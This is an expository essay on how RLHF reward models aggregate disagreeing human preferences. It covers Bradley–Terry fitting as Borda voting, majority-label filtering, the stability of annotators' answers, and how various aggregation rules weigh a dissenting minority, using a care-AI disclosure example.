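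The Bradley–Terry model gives each reply *y* a score *r*(*y*) and assumes that people prefer *y* to another reply *z* with probability

P(*y* over *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means winning 95%. To find the scores, developers minimise a loss, which measures how badly the scores predict the annotators' choices. Each comparison adds

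log(1 + e^(−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected))))

to the loss, so a comparison costs little if the chosen reply scores much higher and a lot if it scores much lower.

Suppose a hundred annotators compare a reply that offers to call the patient's family with one that promises to keep quiet, and seventy choose the call. The loss is lowest when the call scores 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is about 0.7. The thirty who disagreed affect the score, since the lead would be larger without them. But the reward model's input includes only the request and the reply, not who the annotator was, so it gives each reply one score for everybody, and the formula treats any departure from that score as chance. Seventy people who would always choose the call and thirty who would always reject it produce the same score as a hundred people who each choose it at random 70% of the time.

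The answer the thirty preferred can then almost disappear in the next stage of training. Developers train the language model to write high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting far from how it wrote before. According to Halpern and colleagues, the ideal result makes the probability of each reply proportional to its old probability times e^(β*r*), where β is larger if the penalty is weaker. If both replies were equally likely initially and β is 1, the assistant offers to call 70% of the time. If β is 5, it offers to call 98.6% of the time and promises to keep quiet in about one conversation in seventy.

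### Why the compromise wins

With three replies, the highest fitted score can go to a reply that isn't the majority's first choice. Suppose the assistant can phone the daughter (A), tell the doctor (B) or keep quiet (C). Of the annotators, 55% rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. The table shows how often each reply wins its comparisons.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
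| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: phone the daughter | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B: tell the doctor | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C: keep quiet | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

The Borda rule ranks options by these totals, so B wins even though most annotators prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same ranking: with A's score fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

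This agreement is a theorem. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, compare every pair of replies equally often and let each reply have whatever score fits best. Then the fitted reward ranks the replies exactly as the Borda rule does. The proof has two steps:

1. At the lowest loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. For each reply, this requires the average win rate that the model predicts to equal the average win rate in the data.
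2. A reply's predicted average win rate rises with its score. A reply with a higher average win rate in the data must therefore have a higher score.

In the example, the model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 45% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong even though their sum, 1.45, is correct. Anyone who read the fitted model as a survey would wrongly conclude that 63% of people would rather tell the doctor than phone the daughter.

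The mathematics comes from ranking players in tournaments. According to Halpern and colleagues, the equality in the first step appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. Anderson and colleagues published the link to Borda voting in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF. In sport, it is reasonable to attribute an upset to chance, because the better player sometimes has a bad day, but an annotator who prefers silence may be expressing a real preference. Developers may not notice that they have chosen a voting rule. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that RLHF can amount to Borda voting when its designers meant to stay neutral.

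People disagree about whether this is a good rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes two people who rank red over green over blue, and three who rank blue over red over green. Red beats blue by 7 to 6 under Borda even though three of the five put blue first, a result the paper calls counterintuitive. Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, although critics say it rewards blandness. In the care example, nobody puts telling the doctor last, while 45% put phoning the daughter last, so B seems a reasonable choice.

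However, the 45% get this compromise only because B does better than A against C. If C makes up less than a tenth of the replies that annotators see, A wins instead. This could happen by accident if a language model writes the replies and produces nine wordings of "phone the daughter" for every one wording of each other reply. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to near-duplicates, though someone must first decide which replies count as similar.

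The majority could also defeat the compromise by misreporting their preferences, a weakness of Borda that Siththaranjan and colleagues discuss. If 55 of 100 annotators want to phone the daughter, and 36 of them pretend to prefer silence to telling the doctor, B's total falls to 1.09 and A wins with 1.10. Paid annotators who never meet are unlikely to arrange this, but organised users who rate a chatbot's replies might.

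### When is the disagreement really random?

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but that the reward model isn't given, such as who the annotator is. They prove that hidden context does no harm under a condition on the differences between how much each person likes a reply and how much people like it on average. If these differences have the same distribution for every reply, and a person's difference on one reply is independent of their difference on another, then Bradley–Terry training ranks replies by how much people like them on average. A few unusual distributions aside, this is when treating disagreement as noise gives the right ranking.

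This condition holds for someone who slightly misjudges each reply at random, but not for someone who cares about privacy, because if he dislikes phoning the daughter more than most people do, he probably also dislikes telling the doctor more than most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Because these users outnumber the students who need the grant, the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20% each gain 50. Mentioning it benefits the average user by 9.2 units, but four in five comparisons favor leaving it out.

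Better fitting can't solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover people's average satisfaction from comparisons alone, because a comparison shows which reply someone prefers but not by how much. They also warn that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Cederborg's fanatics, who gained bargaining power by wanting something terrible, are an example of this danger.

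### Giving every pair to the majority

Halpern and colleagues find that the developers of many prominent systems keep only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the reward model.

In the 55/45 example, the majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. Once the developers remove the minority answers as noise, A wins both its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the reward model ranks A first. This is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority vote. Removing the minority answers changes the winner from telling the doctor to phoning the daughter. It also makes the 55–45 vote for A over B look the same in the data as the unanimous vote for B over C.

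The Copeland and Borda rules are easy to confuse. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to finding a Copeland winner. This is right when each pair is labeled with the majority's choice, but not when the model is trained on every vote. In the paper's example, people are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair, so the two rules give the same result.

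Developers can also lose minority answers by collecting only one judgment for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF respects majorities in this case, but a single label is automatically the majority label for its pair, whoever gave it. If 45% of annotators prefer B to A, there is a 45% chance that the one who compares them prefers B, and the data would not show that most people disagree with her.

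### What removing dissent gains, and what it costs

If a question has a correct answer, removing minority labels can make the data much better. Suppose five annotators judge each pair of replies to factual questions, and each is independently right 80% of the time. Developers could flip the minority's labels to match the majority's, give each minority label half weight, or filter out every pair on which the five disagree.

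The table compares these methods on factual questions and on value questions that each split the public 70 to 30 between telling the family and keeping quiet.

| Treatment | Factual questions: labels that are correct | Value questions: labels for telling the family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every label | 80% | 70% |
| Give minority labels half weight | 87% | 77% |
| Flip minority labels | 94% | 84% |
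| Keep only unanimous pairs | 99.9% | 99% |

Filtering is the most accurate method on factual questions, but it keeps only a third of the pairs. On value questions it keeps 17%, and a developer looking at those pairs would see almost complete agreement among the public. The calculation is the same for both kinds of question, so filtering removes genuine disagreement as effectively as it removes mistakes.

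If each of the five annotators is right only 40% of the time, flipping minority labels to match the majority lowers the share of correct labels from 40% to 32%, as Condorcet's theorem would predict.

A developer can flip labels even when each pair has only one. The developer fits a reward model, finds the labels to which it assigns a very low probability, reverses them and fits the model again. If the model gives a label a 90% chance of being wrong, and its probabilities are accurate, flipping raises the chance that the label is correct from 10% to 90%. But on a value question, the labels with the lowest probabilities are likely to come from people with unusual values.

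Training on majority labels may help only slightly on ordinary chatbot requests. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models either on majority labels or on every annotator's label, then tested how often each model predicted individual annotators' choices. Accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all labels on MultiPref, and 68.3% and 67.8% on HelpSteer2. These tests don't measure how much flipping minority labels would help on purely factual questions, because most of the disagreements in both datasets were about other things.

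### Reward models that can't tell a split from a consensus

Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement only because the creators of the two collections gave them the individual judgments. Earlier public collections had one annotator per pair or had already merged the votes, and the original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite replies and at least one had more than a slight preference.

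They sorted the causes into ten categories under four headings: unclear requests, style, refusals and errors. After length, the most common style cause was format, such as whether to use lists and headings, which contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Taste in creative writing contributed to 14% and 22% respectively, and how much expertise a reply assumed contributed to 10% in each. In MultiPref, 20% of disagreements involved two replies that declined a request in different ways, for example by correcting a prejudiced question or by apologising first. HelpSteer2 had none, so the mix of causes depends heavily on what people ask the chatbot.

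The researchers then trained reward models on each collection and measured how confident the models were in their preferred reply on new pairs.

| How annotators voted | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| They diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
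| They diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident about the most divided pairs than about the agreed ones. The test sets were small, with 74 strongly divided pairs in MultiPref and 69 in HelpSteer2, so a gap of a few points means little. But a model that detected disagreement should have been much closer to 50% confidence on these pairs, and none was. Training on every label lowered confidence about equally on agreed and divided pairs. Using small score gaps to identify divided pairs worked slightly worse than guessing.

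Keeping the minority's labels is therefore not enough if the model has no way to represent a split. The reward model can instead predict a spread of scores for each reply as well as an average. Zhang and colleagues built a version that predicted choices as accurately as the standard model. Given one divided pair and one other pair, it would pick out the divided one about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but still misses many splits.

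Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier tested a similar idea on data in which some annotators had been told to choose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on this data scored the harmful reply higher on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A model that predicted a range of possible scores for each reply, and ranked replies by a pessimistic estimate from that range, did so on 13%. It was 66% accurate on helpfulness comparisons, against 68% for the standard model. In this data, the disagreement was useful information because a reply that one group liked and the other hated was often dangerous.

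Developers who replace human judges with a language model face the same difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed about and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. The researchers also examined the fifty most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot test with an AI judge. In 21 of them, people could disagree about whether the chatbot should comply with the request, and the judge always preferred the reply that complied. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever anyone might object would lose points for refusing.

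### Overruling everybody

Under the Borda theorem, if all annotators prefer one reply to another, the preferred reply gets the higher score, because it also does at least as well against every other reply. But the theorem assumes that each reply's score can be set independently, while a real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can judge replies nobody has compared.

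Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that this restriction can make a reward model reverse a preference that every annotator shares. They study linear reward models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. For Bradley–Terry and a wide range of other losses, they construct cases in which the best-fitting weights rank two replies in the opposite order from every annotator, even when each annotator provides a full ranking. The model could still express any one annotator's preferences, because they assume that, for each annotator, some set of weights would reproduce that person's ranking.

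An example based on their construction uses six replies about the patient's drinking, each scored for how much it tells the family and how tactful it is.

| Reply | Disclosure | Tact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Full report | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2. Full report, one detail fewer | 2.0 | 1 |
| 3. Short note | 1.1 | 1 |
| 4. Short note, one detail fewer | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5. A blunt hint | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6. A slightly kinder refusal to say anything | 0 | 0.05 |

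Two thirds of the annotators rank replies by disclosure plus three times tact. The other third want as little disclosure as possible and don't care about tact. Everyone prefers reply 6 to reply 5, the majority because it is more tactful and the minority because it discloses less. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all fifteen pairs gives a weight of about 0.42 to disclosure and 0.09 to tact, so reply 5 scores higher (0.042) than reply 6 (0.004).

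In the other fourteen pairs, two thirds of the annotators prefer the reply that discloses more. A score based almost entirely on disclosure predicts those votes well, and the unanimous pair has little influence because its two replies are so similar. (The majority's weights here differ from those in the published proof. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains an incorrect value, which can be corrected without changing the theorem.)

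Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that a more flexible reward model can still violate unanimity, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its weights. They describe the model as having a limited capacity to separate replies, most of which goes to the comparisons that affect the loss most. In an idealised setting, they recover unanimity for linear models by choosing pairs of replies whose differences are spread evenly across all directions and are equal in size. Developers might therefore protect a consensus by choosing more carefully which replies people compare.

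Ge and colleagues prove that a linear model fitted to majority labels, which record only the answer most annotators preferred, follows the majority's ranking whenever it can express that ranking. But they also prove that no linear rule that uses only majority preferences can always respect unanimity. A preference shared by all 100 annotators gets the same label as one shared by 51, so the rule can't give the unanimous preference special protection.

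It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Large groups of annotators seldom agree completely, and Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. Nasipuri and colleagues did test linear models on real preference data, and their method produced 16% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting. The ordinary method therefore does overrule annotators on real data, but the violations counted include overruled majorities as well as overruled consensus.

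## How can a real dissenting preference be told from a careless or unstable answer?

Reward models learn from whatever annotators choose, including choices made without reading the replies. Researchers can find out how much of a disagreement is carelessness by asking the same people the same question again, once they have had time to forget their first answer. They then compare how often two people disagree with how often one person changes her answer.

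Suppose everyone in the care survey thinks the AI may tell the family about the patient's drinking, but each person accidentally gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. About 70 people would say yes and 30 would say no. Two people would disagree when exactly one of them slips, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. One person asked twice would also give different answers 42% of the time, because she has the same 30% chance of slipping each time. Now suppose 70 people really think yes, 30 really think no, and nobody slips. Two people would still disagree about 42% of the time, but each person would give the same answer both times.

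A formula covers the cases in between. Let *m* be the share of people who really hold the minority view and *w* the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers.

1. Two people who share a view disagree at the rate *w*, like one person answering twice.
2. Two people with opposite views give different answers if neither slips or if both do, which happens at the rate 1 − *w*.
3. Two people chosen at random hold opposite views with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*).

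Putting these together gives

disagreement between people = *w* + 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − 2*w*).

If people change their own answers 10% of the time when asked again, and disagree with each other 30% of the time, then 2*m*(1 − *m*) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and *m*, the share of people who actually hold the minority preference, is about 15%. In the care survey, where the overall split stays at 70 to 30, the estimate depends on how many of the hundred people change their answers the second time.

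| People who change their answer | Estimated share who really object |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 42 | 0% |

A little carelessness therefore explains very little of a 70–30 split.

The formula assumes that each person has one real view, keeps it between the two surveys and doesn't just repeat an answer she remembers. It also assumes that slips are independent and that everyone is equally likely to make them. This last assumption can fail badly. Suppose 60 of the hundred people answer at random and the other 40 all mean yes. About 30 of those 60 will change their answer, and the formula will give an estimate of 18% real objectors when there are none. The gap between the two rates shows that people differ in some lasting way, but they may differ in how carefully they answer rather than in what they prefer.

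Asking the same people more times can settle this. After ten rounds, the 60 tappers would each say no about five times, and the other 40 people never would. If instead 18% really objected and everyone was equally careless, 18 people would say no about eight times each, and the other 82 about twice.

### What one answer per person can't reveal

Asking each person a second question can help even if it doesn't repeat the first. One comparison per person can't show whether people are indifferent or evenly split, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of this. The paper describes each reply by a list of features and each person by the weight they give each feature, and assumes that people choose the reply with the higher weighted total. With enough people, one comparison each reveals the average weights, and therefore which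 reply gives the highest average satisfaction, but not how widely people's weights vary around that average.

For example, half of one population might want replies that tell families as much as possible and half as little as possible, while nobody cares about length. In a second population, half might want long replies and half short ones, while nobody cares what families are told. If each person makes one comparison, both populations split 50–50 on every pair of replies.

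Each person could make two comparisons between a reply that tells the family more and one that tells them less. The more revealing reply is longer in the first comparison and shorter in the second. People who care about disclosure will choose the more revealing reply both times or not at all, while people who care about length will choose it exactly once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of weights. One is enough if people can also say whether their preference is strong. The proof requires that satisfaction is a weighted total of known features, and that researchers can find pairs of replies that differ in any combination of features they want to test. It also requires people to choose the reply they like better, or to make errors that follow a known pattern such as the Bradley–Terry model. An unknown number of people answering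 at random would break that condition. Researchers must also know which answers came from the same person, but Ge and colleagues note that developers typically don't keep this information.

### How stable are moral answers?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second. Each session had 60 cases. Six of these, three easy and three controversial, came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. In one controversial case, patient A would gain 25 years of life and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, could work 30 hours a week, and had waited two years longer.

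On the controversial cases, participants gave an answer other than their usual one about 10% to 18% of the time. The table shows the results for the three controversial cases in the second study, with the repeat-question formula applied in the last column.

| Case | Answers for the less popular patient | How often people gave their usual answer | Estimated share who really prefer that patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
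| 1 | 37% | 86% | 33% |
| 2 | 47% | 86% | 46% |
| 3 | 28% | 88% | 23% |

Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked the same question twice. Some participants wavered much more than others, which brings the average down to about 20%. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that everyone wavers equally, but they suggest that most of the disagreement was between people who really preferred different patients.

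The wavering doesn't look like carelessness either. Participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on the easy cases, where careless people would also have made mistakes. They took longer on the controversial cases, averaging nine or ten seconds compared with about seven and a half, and answered less consistently on the cases they found difficult. In the second study, they were asked to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Many were probably torn between the patients. A researcher who used easy questions to measure how often people make mistakes would therefore underestimate how much they waver on hard ones.

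Studies of other kinds of judgment also find that people are more consistent with themselves than with one another. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), annotators rated ambiguous pictures of events twice, five months apart. Their earlier and later ratings had a correlation of 0.79, while the correlation between annotators was about 0.67. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of AI replies were on a five-point scale. When a pair was repeated, no one's rating changed by more than one point, though agreement between annotators was only low to moderate. In a case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), annotators had stable individual tendencies, and some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently disagreed.

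### Answers with no opinion behind them

People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on many policy issues, many respondents' answers given months apart were almost uncorrelated. He called such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering a "don't know" option can greatly change a survey's results.

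*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers should look for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine annotators' preferences. The paper sorts answers into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | How to recognise it | What to do with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No real preference | It changes when the same question comes up again | Exclude it or give it less weight |
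| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever came to mind | It changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | A problem with the task, such as an unread reply or an unclear criterion | It makes no sense given the content, or groups understand the question differently | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value | It survives repeats and rewording, and fits the person's related answers | Use it for training |

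They applied these tests to PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations in which people scored replies from 1 to 100. They looked for cases in which the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on two very similar prompts. This happened in 19.9% of the similar pairs, and 26.6% of annotators did it at least once.

Those figures probably exaggerate the inconsistency, because similar prompts don't always get similar replies. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the annotator scored two different replies, and one may have been better. In 44 pairs, the prompt, the reply and the AI model were all the same. Those 44 are real failures of the repeat test, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the identical items that people scored consistently.

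Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, such as one annotator's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello". They classified another 14 as constructed preferences. For example, one person's score for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model fell from 87 to 54, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced at first and evasive later. They classified four as artifacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, and the last as a real but unsettled view about whether a chatbot should agree with a political statement.

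The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 about subjective questions, values or set tasks. This pattern is partly a result of their method, because they used the content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. Only four of the cases involved contested values, too few to show much about moral dissent.

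One test of the effect of wording used PluriHarms, a collection in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The annotators had passed attention checks, so inattention is unlikely to explain all of this. But one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people on average rated one version of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other. Some may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

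Repeating a small share of items can be enough to check for unstable answers. For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They think 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency. A single repeat would be a weak test, because someone who answers at random has a 50% chance of passing.

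### Consistent answers to different questions

A person can consistently answer differently from the majority without disagreeing with it, because they may have understood the question differently. In the care survey, anyone who took "may tell" to mean telling without a warning would say no every time. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators choosing the more "helpful" reply. One looks for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on, and each applies their own standard consistently.

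Researchers need other methods to detect this, such as interviewing annotators about how they understood the question. They can also check for differential item functioning, which occurs when people who agree on related questions answer this one differently depending on which group they belong to. The makers of the care AI could ask separately about calls with and without a warning. They would also have to test for false beliefs, because someone who thinks the patient's medicine is harmless with alcohol will give the same mistaken answer every time.

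Two answers to a question can also both be right. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If annotators have to choose one date, someone who would accept either appears to disagree with everyone who chose the other.

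Chua and colleagues asked twenty Malaysians to judge AI replies to questions about local life, and let them accept or reject each reply separately instead of forcing a choice between replies. Three people judged the same three replies to each of 107 prompts. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more replies were each accepted by at least two people. When the researchers kept only the most accepted reply to each prompt, the reply in position C was kept 14 times, although a majority had accepted it for 73 prompts.

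The 79% is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all the replies, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The result shows that people will accept several replies if they can, but not that they agree about which ones. Their willingness to accept several is still enough to make a forced choice misleading. Thirty annotators might prefer a gently worded offer to call the family and seventy a brisk one, and they might choose the same way every time, though nobody objects to either. Asking which replies they would reject would separate these thirty from people who don't want the family called at all.

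### Who disappears with the unstable answers?

A developer who deletes unstable answers may remove some kinds of people more than others. A minority can lose a larger share of its members even if everyone is equally careful. If ten of the hundred people in the care survey change their answer when asked again and the overall split stays the same, five must have moved in each direction. Deleting all ten removes a sixth of the people who first said no but only a fourteenth of those who first said yes. This isn't necessarily unfair, because the objectors' share falls from 30% to 28%, which matches the formula's estimate of how many really object.

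The results from PluriHarms are more worrying. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. In their simulations with five annotators per prompt, filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed count, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Age, sex, race, education, politics and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, though a sample of 97 annotators could have missed a small effect. The filter therefore removes people with more permissive views, but doesn't seem to remove particular demographic groups.

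This filtering may also remove people who judge case by case. Rather than repeating questions, the researchers measured inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random selections of prompts. Prompts within a theme differ in seriousness, so somebody who distinguishes between them may look less consistent than somebody who rates them all alike. For example, a respondent who would report a binge to the family but not a glass of wine could look less reliable than one who would report any drinking. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

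Xu and colleagues defend keeping the variation for a different reason. They use "human label variation", a term Plank introduced in 2022, to mean legitimate disagreement among annotators as opposed to mistakes. They write that language technology researchers used to treat this variation as noise, and later as a signal that could improve a system's performance. Xu and colleagues want researchers to treat it as an end in itself because it reflects the diversity of human values. On this view, developers would have a reason to preserve it even if a reward model trained on majority labels scored just as well.

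This view allows researchers to discard careless answers, since Xu and colleagues, like Kraus and Kroll, count them as errors. But it needs a way to separate variation from error, which Xu and colleagues admit is difficult in practice. People who are torn are the hardest to classify. Someone who gives the kidney to patient A on six days and to patient B on four hasn't settled on either, but her answers show that she sees a strong case for both. Deleting her answers loses that information, and so does recording her as a supporter of A.

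Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's answers, not only the combined label. If the data also included repeated questions, other researchers could see which annotators a filter had removed and restore any they thought it had removed wrongly.

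## Which aggregation rules give a minority guaranteed weight?

Suppose the makers of the care AI have repeated their questions and cleared up the misunderstandings, and thirty people still object. The makers now have to decide how much weight to give those thirty. Under one well-known form of averaging everyone's preferences, a 30% minority wins less than 30% of its disputes, even though averaging looks fair.

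### What averaging gives the thirty

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed in 2018 to describe each participant by a preference vector, a list of the weights that person gives to each feature of an outcome, and to average the vectors. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how often a minority would win under this method. Their model has two groups, each with a single preference vector of length 1, and cases that are equally likely to point in any direction.

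In the care AI example, each decision affects the patient's safety and his privacy. Seventy people care only about safety and thirty only about privacy, so the two groups' vectors are at right angles. The groups disagree when a decision would improve safety and harm privacy, or the reverse, which is half of the time. The average vector gives safety a weight of 0.7 and privacy a weight of 0.3, so the thirty get their way in a disagreement only if the effect on privacy is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as large as the effect on safety.

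The angles between the arrows determine what share of disputes the minority wins. Two arrows *a* degrees apart give different answers in *a*/180 of all cases. The two groups' arrows are 90° apart, so the groups disagree in 90/180 of cases. The average arrow lies arctan(0.3/0.7), or 23.2°, from the majority's arrow, so the system goes against the majority in 23.2/180 of cases. The minority therefore wins 23.2/90 of the disputes, or 26%.

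Now suppose the thirty also regard extra safety measures as a nuisance, so that the two groups' arrows are 120° apart. The average arrow extends 0.7 + 0.3 cos 120° = 0.55 in the majority's direction and 0.3 sin 120° = 0.26 to the side. It therefore points 25.3° away from the majority's arrow, and the minority wins 25.3/120, or 21%, of the disputes.

| Angle between the groups | Cases they dispute | Disputes the 30% win |
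| --- | --- | --- |
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

As the groups disagree more, more of the minority's weight cancels out the majority's and less of it changes the direction of the average.

These figures apply when everyone reports honestly. Because every vector has the same length, nobody can gain by claiming to care more, but people can gain by reporting a false direction. At 90°, if the majority stays honest, the thirty can raise their share from 26% to at most 28%. The seventy can gain much more. If they point about 25° away from their true preference, on the side opposite the minority, they cancel the minority's pull and win every dispute. In the care survey, they would have to claim to dislike privacy when they are indifferent to it.

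A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of definite reports, one from each group, where neither group could do better by changing its own. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium. With a 70/30 split, an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the groups are less than about 155° apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't have to conspire, because each person only needs to know the sizes of the groups and where the average points.

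Taking the median weight for each feature, instead of the mean, would stop any individual from gaining by misreporting their weights. But if seventy out of a hundred people share one vector, the median is that vector, and the other thirty have no influence on the result even when everyone is honest.

### One dispute under five rules

Other rules treat the thirty very differently. Suppose the system can vary its answer between conversations and tells the family with probability *p*. Each of the seventy gains 1 when it tells the family, each of the thirty gains 1 when it keeps quiet, and everyone gains 0 from the answer they don't prefer.

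| Rule | What it does | How often the system tells | The same, if silence is worth 3 to each of the thirty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average welfare | Maximises the average gain | 100% | 0% |
| Nash welfare | Maximises the product of everyone's gains | 70% | 70% |
| Worst-off group | Maximises the smaller group gain | 50% | 75% |
| Maximal lottery | Picks answers that no rival beats by majority | 100% | 100% |
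| Random dictatorship | Draws a person at random and does what they want | 70% | 70% |

Suppose 70 people want the system to tell and 30 do not, all with equal stakes, and the system tells with probability *p*. The average gain, 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), is highest when the system always tells. Nash welfare, the product *p*⁷⁰(1 − *p*)³⁰, is highest at *p* = 0.7, which gives the thirty a proportional share. The worst-off rule sets *p* to 0.5, even if the minority is a single person.

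In the last column, the thirty care three times as much. Maximizing average welfare now leads to permanent silence, because 30 × 3 is more than 70 × 1. The Nash welfare result doesn't change, since tripling some people's gains multiplies the product for every option by the same number. The worst-off rule now gives the thirty fewer silent conversations, because they need fewer to gain as much as the seventy. The two groups' gains are equal when *p* = 3(1 − *p*), or 75%.

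### Counting how strongly people feel

Maximizing average welfare gives a minority influence on one shared answer, according to its size and the strength of its preferences, but guarantees it nothing, because the minority loses whenever its total welfare at stake is smaller than the majority's. The best-known argument for this rule is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences obey the usual axioms for choices under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

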